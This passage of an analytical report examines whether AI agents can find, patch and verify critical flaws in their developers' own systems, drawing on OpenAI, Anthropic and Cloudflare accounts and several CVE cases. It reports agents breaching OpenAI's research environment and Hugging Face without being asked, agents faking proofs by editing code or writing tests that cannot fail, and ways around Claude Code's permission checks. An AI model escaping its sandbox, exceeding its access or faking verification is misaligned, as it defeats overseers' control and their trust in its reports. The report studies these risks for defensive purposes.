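Codex produced the patches, which is good evidence that a model can write patches for its developer's own code. This doesn't show that Codex worked without direction. OpenAI says its staff improved the routing, priorities and instructions during the work, but it doesn't say how often reviewers rejected a patch or asked for a different one.

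The rollback rate is the easiest figure to misread. Engineers usually roll back, or undo, a released change because something has visibly broken. Users would have noticed nothing wrong with the scheduler's bad patch, which left renaming unprotected, so nobody would have rolled it back. In Team Atlanta's experiment, 66 of the 145 wrong patches treated only a symptom or added a check that was too weak. Such patches can stay in place for years without anyone complaining.

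A fifth of the patches that passed automatic checks for Team Atlanta's best agents were wrong. If OpenAI had deployed 1,000 fixes and the same share were wrong, a rollback rate of 0.53% would have removed about five of the 200 wrong fixes and left about 195 in place. The real number of wrong fixes is probably much lower, because people reviewed consequential changes before deployment and the agents could test against running services. The rollback rate doesn't show how much lower, and it measures the combined work of Codex and its reviewers.

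None of the percentages is for critical flaws alone. OpenAI sorted findings by priority instead of publishing CVSS scores, and its early severity labels were too broad and varied with the instructions the agents received. It responded by fixing the wording of the criteria, adding repeatable tests and recording which priorities human reviewers expected. This probably made the labels more consistent, but an outsider still can't tell how many of the flaws the sprint dealt with, if any, would score 9.0 or above.

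OpenAI promised a technical post, and in November India TV News was still reporting that the company would soon share more about how it organised the exercise and which tools it used. The post would be most useful if it gave the outcome for each critical finding. OpenAI has a commercial interest in these figures because it now sells a product called Daybreak Defense Factory.

### Merged patches and deployed fixes

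Follow-up checks at OpenAI showed that some patches teams had merged were not running on its machines. Merging changes the shared source code, but a service keeps running the old version until somebody builds and deploys the new one. In a cluster of several thousand machines, some may receive a patched job scheduler days after the others, or never. An agent that tested the merged code would find no flaw, but an attacker could still submit a job without a password to any machine that had missed the update.

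A model could make this kind of error, wrongly recording a flaw as closed, even after writing a perfect root-cause fix and proving it correct. To validate the fix properly, it has to know everywhere the code runs and test the deployed version in each place, which requires an up-to-date inventory and access to live systems.

After a small trial, OpenAI expanded the checks and began posting comments on confirmed fixes. It kept automatic reopening switched off while it worked out how to allow for deployment delays, because a ticket would otherwise reopen repeatedly while its fix was still reaching some machines. At that stage, a "closed" verdict was reversed only if someone noticed the failed check and acted on it.

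A later edition of the overview, OpenAI's *Defense Factory*, charts urgent and high-priority findings marked as done over five weeks. According to the chart's caption, marking a finding as done doesn't prove that anyone independently verified the deployed fix.

### Models that probe training environments

Most of OpenAI's figures concern its services in general, while Anthropic has described work closer to training infrastructure. According to *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026), Anthropic has, since it developed Mythos Preview, used its models to look for weaknesses in the sandboxes where it trains and tests models. It also has pre-release models try to escape from its virtual machines so that it can patch whatever they find. An automated reviewer checks changes to infrastructure code before they merge.

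Anthropic doesn't say how many weaknesses its models found, how severe they were, or who fixed them. People clearly did much of the wider work. The company moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, where they restricted access to model weights and blocked outgoing traffic from computing clusters by default.

The post gives one figure for defects in training systems. In April, Anthropic froze changes to its reinforcement learning environments, the simulated tasks on which models practise and earn rewards. During the freeze, it flagged over 10% of the environments in use for broken tasks, faulty settings or rewards that a model could earn by cheating. Anthropic also rebuilt the review process and asked the environments' owners to make repairs. Most of these defects probably weren't security vulnerabilities, but the figure suggests that training infrastructure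 can contain many faults that ordinary use doesn't reveal.

In October, OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* reported a similar exercise, in which the company used its strongest models to attack the boundaries of its training and evaluation environments, and they found ways through. OpenAI had already learned in July that its agents could do this without being asked. That month, according to *The Defender's Window* by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, they used previously unknown flaws and leaked passwords to break through OpenAI's research infrastructure and into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

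This is good evidence that models can find new flaws in their developer's training infrastructure, some of which may be critical if an attacker can exploit them over the network. Once a model finds a way through a boundary, the developer can test the repair by trying the same route again. The repair may still leave other routes open, and a model that stops after its first successful escape won't have looked for them.

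### Cloudflare's scans of its own code

Cloudflare, whose network carries and protects traffic for millions of websites, has published more about its methods than either developer. It scans its code with other companies' models, so its successes don't show that a model can repair its own developer's systems. But Cloudflare is scanning its own private production code, which is more like a developer's systems than the Linux kernel is.

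In May, Cloudflare's *Project Glasswing: what Mythos showed us* (2026) reported that the company had run Mythos Preview on more than fifty of its repositories. By June, Cloudflare had built a harness that covered 128 repositories, which it describes in *Build your own vulnerability harness* (2026). Agents map each repository, search it for one class of attack at a time and try to prove what they find. A second system, based on a different model, then removes duplicates and judges whether an attacker could reach each flaw in the live service.

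| Stage, lifetime totals in June 2026 | Findings |
|---|---|
| Raw candidates | 20,799 |
| Survived the first validation | about 12,057 |
| In the shared pool, with findings from another harness | 13,841 |
| Removed as duplicates | 5,442 |
| Set aside as low-risk or in the wrong repository | 1,154 |
| Left for engineering teams | 7,245 |

Duplicates made up 39% of the pool, close to OpenAI's 37%. Cloudflare doesn't claim to know how many flaws it misses. In its early tests, a single run found only about half the bugs that several runs found together, and repeated runs of the full harness still find new ones. So a clean result from one run is poor evidence that a system is safe.

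The model provider sometimes returned errors as ordinary text, so the harness could record a search that had never run as a finished task with no findings. Cloudflare now checks the text of responses for such errors and repeats any search that ends without a finding. A developer that let an agent close flaws unsupervised would need similar protection, because a retest that silently fails to run looks the same as one that finds nothing.

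The agents also produced false proofs. Some edited the source code so that their exploit would work, then reported the bug they had just created. Others wrote tests that could not fail, such as one showing that a command meant to run programs does so. Cloudflare now requires every finding to name the attacker and the boundary the attack crosses, and to include a test that works on the unmodified code. A separate agent tries to disprove each finding and can't report any of its own, so it gains nothing by inventing flaws.

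Cloudflare argues that a different model makes a better judge because its training gave it different tendencies. Song's experiment with planted errors offers only limited support for this, and Cloudflare doesn't report a controlled comparison. Cloudflare's experience does support the narrower claim that an agent with separate instructions catches errors that the first agent misses when checking its own work.

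Every confirmed finding comes with a proposed patch. An agent called the Fixer adapts the patch to the repository's style and runs the new test before and after the change. If the test doesn't fail on the old code and pass on the patched code, or if other tests break, the system stops the change and alerts a person. The scheduler's bad patch would pass this check if the test only submitted jobs. The Fixer can't merge anything itself, and a person has to review each change.

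People also have to supply any tools, machines or configuration files that the agents lack. An agent adds a request to a shared list, and the harness repeats the task once someone has provided the item. The agents had written to the list 25,472 times by June. One agent needed a FreeBSD machine to confirm an attack. Many of these requests are probably duplicates or easy to satisfy, but the total suggests that missing equipment limits autonomous validation about as often as missing skill does. Cloudflare, like OpenAI, has a commercial interest here, since it offers customers a service that finds vulnerabilities and proposes patches.

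### The case for fewer human gates

OpenAI's argument for reducing human involvement is the strongest, and it rests mainly on speed. The company expects attackers to use fleets of agents to exploit weaknesses long before a process that depends on people can find and patch them. Brockman adds that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are only a few months behind the best models in this field. Developers therefore have only a short period in which their models are better than most attackers' models.

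Cloudflare's timings show that deploying patches takes longer than finding the flaws and writing the fixes. For a typical repository of about 30,000 lines, its system takes around 14 hours to find, validate and deduplicate flaws and to prepare patches for about 80 of them. The Fixer takes an average of five minutes per patch. Even the ten or so most urgent fixes then take five days to reach production. Some of that delay comes from human review and some from release schedules, which would still cause delay without human review.

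In June, OpenAI argued that models now find vulnerabilities faster than defenders can deal with them and that deploying patches is the harder problem (SecurityWeek, *OpenAI Refocuses Cybersecurity Efforts on Patching Over Discovery*). Anthropic had a similar problem with its training environments. A person had to make a decision about each environment that its monitors flagged, and by spring new faults were appearing faster than staff could filter or fix them.

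Human review can also let errors through. Anthropic found that reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings from the automated monitors as false alarms, so flawed environments stayed in training longer than they should have. A reviewer may also lack the knowledge to judge a change. Brockman had ChatGPT, running GPT-5.6 Sol, check his personal website. It found 13 issues in about 15 minutes and spent an hour fixing them. The site is small, and he thinks many of the issues were probably harmless by themselves. But some of the fixes changed settings that he says he wouldn't have known how to configure, so having him approve each change would have added little.

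Finally, the models are getting more reliable. OpenAI reports that Codex Security's false-positive rate fell by more than half during its test period and that it exaggerates severity over 90% less often. At Cloudflare, the share of findings rejected in the first validation fell from 40% to 11%. These gains in finding and judging flaws are a reason to let agents sort reports without supervision, but a much weaker reason to let them approve patches.

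OpenAI proposes removing review gates gradually. It began with small batches and full human review, then dropped repeated manual steps as the results improved. It treated how much work agents could do and what they could change as separate questions. Brockman tells other companies to keep human review for consequential changes. Help Net Security's *OpenAI tightens defenses after AI agents breach research environment* (2026) reports that people at OpenAI remain responsible for high-impact decisions, although some security alerts now trigger limited automatic responses.

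Claims of full automation need careful reading for the same reason. OpenAI's playbook cites Ramp, a corporate card company whose agents fixed about 100 issues in six days. The URL of Ramp's post about this includes "patched with 0 humans", although the playbook says that people reviewed the changes. Both can be true if the agents wrote all the patches, but then only the first two parts of the test could count as passed.

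### The case for keeping them

Cloudflare calls human review of patches "non-negotiable", mainly because when it let a model write patches, a few went out that fixed the original bug but quietly broke something else the code depended on. It also doubts that faster patching would help much. Some security teams now aim to have a patch in production within two hours of a flaw's publication. If the full set of regression tests, which check that old features still work, takes a day, a team can meet that target only by skipping them. Cloudflare would rather put protection in front of its software and limit what an attacker can reach, so that a flaw does less harm until it is patched.

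OpenAI's own statements also support human review. The company stresses the value of Trail of Bits' manual checks in Patch the Planet because its models produce many false positives. In its account of the Linux run, quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI says its AI pipeline found, patched 948 Linux security flaws* (2026), OpenAI said AI-written patches can be correct and robust "with human expert-guided iteration". A model guided this way would fail the second part of the test.

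OpenAI and Cloudflare could test much of this disagreement with data they probably have, since each human review of a patch records whether the reviewer accepted work the agent considered ready. A rejection rate of one patch in 500 over the past few months would suggest that review adds little for the effort it takes, while a rate of one in ten would make it reckless to remove review. Neither company's account includes this rate. It wouldn't fully settle the disagreement, because reviewers also miss faults, but it would be far more informative than a rollback rate.

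Accountability is a separate reason for human approval. Cloudflare says that human approval gives it a cryptographic record showing that it followed its rules for changing live systems. A program could also sign a record, so this argument depends on what auditors, customers and regulators accept. A company that has lost customers' data will need to tell them who decided that the flaw was closed, and at present they are unlikely to accept that a model made the decision.

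Anthropic puts more weight on access. According to Anthropic's *Claude Security*, the tool is limited to the repository it has been invited into, and "Nothing ships without your approval." The tool rechecks its findings to confirm or disprove them, then prepares a patch that a person can inspect. Anthropic presents these limits as a general safety principle for capable agents, and the principle would still apply if every patch were correct.

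The access problem is particularly difficult in training infrastructure. To repair a live scheduler and test it on every machine, an agent needs standing permission to change the cluster. Anthropic, however, spent much of 2026 reducing the number of human and automated accounts with standing access to systems that hold model weights or customer data. This was partly in case its own models broke out of its systems or attackers misused them. An agent with enough access to fix any flaw in the cluster could also create one, and an attacker who gained control of the agent would have the same access.

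A developer could reduce that risk by dividing the work. One agent would write patches without access to live systems, a separate program would deploy them under fixed rules, and a third system would test the result without permission to change anything. OpenAI's loop already separates some of these tasks. But its rule that people review consequential changes probably covers most repairs to training infrastructure, even short ones. A new login check on the scheduler, for example, affects every job on the cluster. So developers will probably automate the repair of critical flaws last, after gaining experience with minor ones.

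OpenAI still plans to use outside help to secure its own systems. On 2 November, it announced that researchers from the security firm Cathedral would join its next internal sprint and use OpenAI's models to look for weaknesses alongside its staff. It is also roughly quadrupling its rewards for outsiders who report critical flaws, according to TechRadar's *'Traditional cyber defenses alone are no longer sufficient'*. The rewards mean that OpenAI expects people outside the company to find critical flaws that its own agents have missed. They don't mean that the models work badly, since paying for outside reports is sensible for any large company.

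## Critical flaws in coding agents and training software, and who found them

Outsiders who report a flaw in a product often publish an account of it, and the maintainers publish a notice telling users to update. These records cover several coding agents and much of the open-source software that developers use to train and serve models. They can show who found a flaw first, who fixed it and sometimes how well the fix worked.

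The table lists six such flaws with official scores. Four of them reach the 9.0 threshold.

| Software | Official score | Critical | Who found the flaw | Who fixed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ray, which spreads jobs across a cluster (CVE-2023-48022) | 9.8 (version 3.1) | Yes | Outside researchers | The developer disputed that it was a flaw |
| OpenCode, a coding agent (CVE-2026-22813) | 9.4 (version 4.0) | Yes | Cloudflare's staff, using OpenCode | OpenCode's developer |
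| PyTorch, a library for training models (CVE-2025-32434) | 9.3 (version 4.0) | Yes | An outside researcher | PyTorch's maintainers |
| NVIDIA Container Toolkit (CVE-2024-0132) | 9.0 (version 3.1) | Yes | Wiz, a security company | NVIDIA, in two attempts |
| OpenCode (CVE-2026-22812) | 8.8 (version 3.1) | No | An outsider, with help from Claude | OpenCode's developer |
| JFrog Artifactory, a package store (CVE-2026-66384) | 5.3 (version 3.1) | No | OpenAI's agents | JFrog |

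### Claude Code flaws found with Claude's help

Claude Code runs on programmers' own machines and is supposed to ask permission before it does anything risky. In 2025 Elad Beber, a researcher at the security company Cymulate, found two ways around this protection. According to SQ Magazine, one let the agent reach files outside its assigned folder, and the other let it run commands without asking.

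Beber had only a scrambled version of the program, so he used a conventional tool to make it more readable and then asked Claude to explain the program's logic and security checks. When an attack failed, he had Claude analyse the failure and suggest a better attack. Beber chose the target and directed the work himself.

Under the three-part test, this counts as a human discovery made with a model's help. Still, a 2025 model could explain the security checks of the agent built around it and help defeat them. Anthropic could have run the same analysis more easily because it had the readable source.

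Anthropic fixed the flaws in versions 0.2.111 and 1.0.20. SQ Magazine doesn't say who wrote the patches or how anyone checked them. It calls both flaws critical but gives no CVSS score, and press reports use that word loosely. Another Claude Code flaw from 2025 let the agent read a file and send its contents over the network without the user's confirmation. OSV's *GHSA-x5gv-jw7f-j6xj* (2025), an entry in a public vulnerability database, scores it 7.1 under CVSS 4.0, below critical, because an attacker could only read data.

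### What outsiders found after the source leak

On 31 March 2026, Anthropic accidentally published a file that let anyone reconstruct Claude Code's readable source code. SecurityWeek's *Critical Vulnerability in Claude Code Emerges Days After Source Leak* (2026) reports that the code had 512,000 lines in 1,900 files. The leak contained no model weights or customer data, but outsiders could now study the security checks without unscrambling the code first.

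Within days, the security company Adversa AI reported a flaw in how Claude Code enforced the rules that users write to forbid certain commands. In some circumstances, Claude Code skipped these rules and asked the user for approval instead, without mentioning that it had done so.

An earlier fix had caused the problem. The interface had been freezing while the program analysed very complicated commands, so Anthropic limited the analysis. A comment in the code called this a safe default, on the grounds that legitimate users don't write such commands. But the model itself can write them after reading malicious instructions hidden in a repository.

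A patch can go wrong in the same way. Anthropic's change stopped the freezing and would have passed a test for it, but the change also weakened a security rule. The comment then gave every later reader, including any model reviewing the code, a reason to accept the change. To find the flaw, the model would have to question an assumption about who writes the commands, even though the code did what the comment described.

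In Adversa's tests, Claude refused to run some obviously malicious commands that the rules should have blocked. The model's caution is a useful second defence, but Adversa argues that better-disguised commands could get past it. SecurityWeek calls the flaw critical but includes no CVSS score or response from Anthropic.

Another company, Phoenix Security, used Anthropic's own models to find flaws in Claude Code. flyingpenguin's *Anthropic Black Eye Grows as External Commodity AI Exposes Vulns* says Phoenix's researchers combined conventional code analysis and manual review with three models. Claude Opus 4.5 sorted the findings, an OpenAI Codex model wrote exploits, and Claude Opus 4.6 validated them. Within hours, the researchers found three flaws that could let an attacker run commands. They then confirmed an attack on version 2.1.91, the latest in early April.

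According to the same post, Anthropic closed the report as "Informative", a label companies generally use when they don't consider the reported behaviour a vulnerability. According to a later passage, this applied to only two of the three flaws. Ottenheimer, who also attacked 1Password's patching study, is openly hostile to Anthropic in the post and doesn't give the company's reasons.

Some of the settings that Phoenix reported are designed to run a command of the user's choice, so it is reasonable to disagree about whether they are flaws. The danger depends on who can write the settings. Programmers who write their own could already run those commands. But if a stranger can supply the settings in a proposed code change, and a build system processes the change automatically, the stranger may be able to steal the company's passwords.

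The post gives a score of 9.9 for that situation, but an official score for a similar problem is much lower. Claude Code Action, which runs the agent in automated workflows on GitHub, had a flaw that let a malicious configuration file in a proposed change run code and steal secrets. OSV's *GHSA-8q5r-mmjf-575q* (2026) lists it at 5.3 under version 4.0 of the scoring system. The scorers assumed that the attacker needs an ordinary account and that certain conditions hold. They rated the damage to the Action itself as low and the damage to other systems as high. The two flaws aren't identical, so the lower score doesn't prove that 9.9 is wrong, but it is a good reason not to count Phoenix's finding as an established critical flaw.

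Ottenheimer argues that Mythos Preview either missed the Phoenix flaws or found them and Anthropic released the software anyway. But Anthropic may not have used Mythos Preview to review this part of Claude Code by then, or the model may have reported the settings and an engineer may have decided they were working as intended.

An agent that fixed the flaws it found would face the same decision. Removing the settings would block an attack but break the tool for every customer who relies on them, and the agent couldn't tell which matters more by running the code.

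### OpenCode examines OpenCode

The critical flaw CVE-2026-22813 was not in Cloudflare's code, although OpenClaw AI, a website about AI agents, claims that a coding agent found it there while analysing the code for Cloudflare. The case is therefore not an example of a company's agent finding a severe flaw in the company's own systems.

CVE-2026-22813 is a flaw in OpenCode, an open-source coding agent (NVD, *CVE-2026-22813 Detail*, 2026) from the vendor anomalyco (MITRE, *Malicious website can execute commands on the local system through XSS*, 2026). Cloudflare (2026) reports in its threat report that its product security team, which had recently started using OpenCode, used the agent in December 2025 to look for vulnerabilities in OpenCode itself.

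The true story is closer to the question than the false one in one respect, because OpenCode was examining its own source code. Several weaknesses in its browser interface together let a malicious website run programs on the user's computer. To see the danger, someone had to connect a mistake in how the interface displayed the model's answers with what the rest of the program could do.

This is the closest public case to a coding agent detecting a critical flaw in its own code, though the code was its own only in the narrowest sense. Cloudflare doesn't say which model OpenCode was running, and there is no evidence that the code belonged to that model's developer.

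It is also unclear how much the agent did alone. In a blog post, Cloudflare (2026) says it "tasked an AI coding agent with a self-vulnerability analysis". The threat report instead says that Cloudflare's team identified the flaw using OpenCode. MITRE's record lists the method of discovery as unknown, and Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-2316* (2026) lists a person's username, apparently the reporter's. The agent may have found the whole chain from a general instruction, or an engineer may have noticed one weakness and asked the agent where it led. The prompts and logs would show which, but Cloudflare's accounts don't include them.

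The agent didn't complete the other two parts of the test. Cloudflare reported the flaw to OpenCode's developer, who fixed it in version 1.1.10. Neither account describes how anyone checked the fix.

### Two OpenCode flaws on either side of 9.0

Sources disagree on whether CVE-2026-22813 is critical. GitHub scored it 9.4 under CVSS 4.0, and NVD lists that score but none of its own. GitLab's *CVE-2026-22813* (2026) gives 9.6 under CVSS 3.1. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-22813* (2026), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, gives 6.1 under CVSS 3, which is medium.

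The scores probably differ because the scorers rated different parts of the attack. Under version 3.1, an attack like this scores 6.1 if it does a little damage to confidentiality and integrity and none to availability. Those values are typical for a malicious script that can't do anything outside a web page. Whoever chose 6.1 probably rated only the display mistake, whereas GitLab rated what the script could do next, which was run programs on the user's machine.

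An agent that scores its own findings could make the same mistake by reporting the weaknesses separately, rating each as medium and leaving them at the bottom of the list. It can identify the critical vulnerability only if it recognises that the weaknesses combine.

OpenCode's other flaw, CVE-2026-22812, closely resembles the one in the invented scheduler. OpenCode started a server that required no login, so another program on the machine, or a website the user visited, could make it run commands. Kodem's *CVE-2026-22812* quotes the reporter as saying that an email to the project on 17 November 2025 got no response. The developer later fixed the flaw in version 1.0.216.

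Claude Opus 4.5 helped analyse the code, score the flaw and write the report, according to OSV's *GHSA-vxw4-wv6m-9hhh* (2026). The human reporter verified the flaw and tested the proof of concept. The division of labour is clearer than in Cloudflare's account, but the record doesn't show whether the person or the model first noticed the missing login.

OSV's *CVE-2026-22812* (2026) gives the flaw a severity score of 8.8. Its vector string matches GitLab's for CVE-2026-22813 except for scope, which GitLab marks as changed. Both flaws let a website run commands on the user's computer, but only CVE-2026-22813 counts as critical, because the scorers judged differently whether the attack crosses a security boundary.

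### The layers beneath a model

Flaws in coding agents mainly endanger the people who install them. A flaw in training or serving software can endanger the model itself, its training data or its users' conversations. That software comes in layers, each of which can fail in its own way:

- The cluster scheduler may accept jobs from strangers, who can then run their own programs on the cluster.
- The container runtime starts each job in a sealed-off environment. If the seal fails, one job can take over the machine and interfere with the others.
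- The package store holds the libraries and other files that builds download. An attacker who can change those files may be able to plant code in every program built from them.
- The model loader reads weights from a file into memory. A badly designed loader may run code hidden in the file.
- The inference server passes users' requests to the model and returns its answers. It often has to accept data from the internet, which makes flaws in it easier to reach.

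A real case in the scheduler layer closely resembles the invented one. In 2023, outside researchers reported that anyone who could reach Ray's interface for submitting jobs could run code on the cluster. The flaw, CVE-2023-48022, has a severity score of 9.8 out of 10. Ray's developer, Anyscale, disputed that it was a vulnerability because Ray's documentation says to run Ray only inside a strictly controlled network. Attackers later broke into Ray clusters that their owners had left open to the internet.

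The researchers had described the behaviour correctly, and Anyscale had warned its users, but the dispute left companies that ran Ray to protect themselves. An agent reviewing one of those companies' clusters would have had to check who could reach the interface, even though the flaw was labelled "disputed".

Wiz found a critical flaw in NVIDIA's Container Toolkit, which lets containers use graphics processors. A malicious container could exploit the flaw to escape and take over its host. NVIDIA scored it, as CVE-2024-0132, at 9.0 out of 10 and released a fix in September 2024. That fix was incomplete, so NVIDIA released another in February 2025 and gave the remaining problem its own number, CVE-2025-23359. The kernel maintainers' first fix for Copy Fail was also faulty.

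The PyTorch flaw, CVE-2025-32434, was in the model loader, which has a restricted mode meant to make untrusted files safe to open. The researcher Ji'an Zhou found that a malicious file could still run code in that mode, and the maintainers fixed this in version 2.6.0. An agent that searched a developer's code for unsafe loading would probably have approved programs that used the restricted mode, because they followed the recommended practice. To find the flaw, it would have had to examine PyTorch's code too.

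Package stores have had critical flaws too. Intruder's *CVE-2022-0668* lists one in Artifactory, scored 9.8, that let an attacker without a login bypass authentication. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Agents Exploited Linux Kernel Flaw on Company’s Own Systems* reports that in July 2026 OpenAI's agents found and used another Artifactory flaw, the previously unknown CVE-2026-66384, in OpenAI's own research environment. Its official score is only 5.3 (medium), according to Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-66384* (2026).

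OpenAI says the developers of vLLM, an open-source inference server, have used OpenAI's security agent, Codex Security, to find and patch issues as part of their normal workflow. An inference server is the kind of software this report is about. But OpenAI mentions this use in only one sentence and doesn't say how many flaws were found, how severe they were or who reviewed the patches. vLLM's maintainers presumably decided which patches to merge.

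### Why a clean test can mislead on a cluster

An agent can find a missing login check by reading the scheduler's source, but the source doesn't show whether anyone can exploit it on a particular cluster. That depends on the addresses the scheduler listens on, the firewall rules and the settings files. The same Ray code was much more dangerous on the open internet than in a private network.

Settings can also undo a good patch. Suppose the scheduler's new version requires a login by default, but the cluster's old settings file turns this off so that an ageing monitoring program can connect. The patch passes every test on a fresh installation, but the live scheduler still accepts jobs from anyone. To verify the fix, the agent has to test it with the settings the cluster actually uses.

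Other flaws depend on what the system is doing at the time. The NVIDIA flaw involved a gap between when the software checked something and when it used it. An attack on such a gap may work only occasionally, so a few failed attempts after a patch are weak evidence that the patch worked. If an attack succeeds once in 100 tries, then 100 tries against an unpatched system will all fail about 37% of the time. As with "closed" verdicts, claiming a success rate below 1% takes 299 clean results in a row, and even that rate may be too high, because an attacker may try thousands of times. It is better for the agent to show from the code that the gap no longer exists.

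An attack can also fail because the service is down. If an agent's patch prevents the scheduler from starting, the proof of concept stops working and the flaw appears fixed. The agent therefore has to show that a legitimate job still runs, ideally on many machines, since a scheduler that can start a job on one machine may still fail to coordinate a thousand.

A developer can't easily restart an entire cluster during a long training run to install a patch, so old and new versions may have to work together for days. During that time, a patched machine may accept unauthenticated messages from machines that don't yet have the login check, and an attacker could imitate one of those. A test in which every machine has the patch would miss this. With three versions of each of the five layers in use, there are 243 possible combinations, and the developer is unlikely to have tested them all.

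OpenAI says Codex Security can test suspected flaws in a running system when users have set up an environment tailored to their project, and that this can further reduce false positives. Copying a web service for such tests may take only a few machines, but a faithful copy of a training cluster needs the same specialized hardware and network equipment, which the developer would usually rather use for training.

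Updating software from outside suppliers adds another delay. JFrog's *Fast Remediation Is the New Trust Model* (2026) says the company can patch its cloud service for all customers immediately, but customers who run Artifactory, its package store, themselves need more time and coordination to install updates. A developer that hosts its own package store for security therefore has to install each fix itself.

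### What the public record leaves out

Public cases make agents look worse at detection than they may be, because the flaws an agent misses are the ones outsiders can report. Suppose one developer's agent fixes 95 of 100 critical flaws before outsiders notice them, and outsiders report the other five. Another developer uses no agent and has only five critical flaws, all of which outsiders report. The public record would show five outside discoveries at each company and omit the 95 flaws the agent found and fixed.

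OpenAI's announcement of Codex Security reports flaws in open-source projects and a critical flaw in OpenAI's own systems. The agent's work on open-source projects had led to fourteen CVE numbers, and the company lists examples that anyone can look up. It gives no CVE number or advisory for the flaw in its own systems. The disclosures differ because people who run software such as OpenSSL or Claude Code on their own machines need to know that they must update, so the maintainers publish a notice. When a company repairs a service that only it operates, its customers don't have to do anything, and the company can fix the flaw without telling them.

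Training infrastructure is even less visible, because customers never use it directly. A flaw in Ray or PyTorch gets a public record because other people use the software, but a missing login in a scheduler that a developer built for its own use probably doesn't get one, whether a person or an agent found it.

Private findings can also far outnumber the public ones. In one month of testing with outside customers, Codex Security scanned more than 1.2 million code changes and reported 792 critical findings and 10,561 high-severity ones. The agent assigned these severity ratings itself. Outsiders can't tell how many of the 792 would score 9.0 or more, how many the customers already knew about, or how many of the resulting patches worked.

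Developers also choose which successes to announce, which makes their models look better. Cloudflare described the OpenCode discovery in a report that recommends automated defence, and OpenAI mentioned its internal flaw while launching a product. Neither had much reason to publish a search that found nothing. A company has even less reason to announce that its agent marked an open flaw as closed if an employee noticed the mistake in time.

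These two biases affect different parts of the test, so they don't cancel out. Outsiders' reports reveal detection failures, but validation failures are much harder to see from outside, because someone who exploits a badly patched flaw may not know that an agent had already declared it fixed. The public learned that NVIDIA's first patch was incomplete only because the company had announced that patch, which gave researchers something to check.

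Beber worked with a 2025 version of Claude, Cloudflare ran its analysis in December 2025, and Phoenix used models that Anthropic has since replaced. The developers' checks at the time had not removed these flaws, but that doesn't show that the developers' current models would miss them, or that anyone had asked the older models to look.

A developer could correct much of this without describing any flaw. Each quarter, it could publish how many critical vulnerabilities it confirmed in its own systems, which CVSS version was used, who scored them, and whether an agent, an employee or an outsider found each one first. It could also report how many fixes went live without human changes and how many flaws it had to reopen after an agent marked them as closed.
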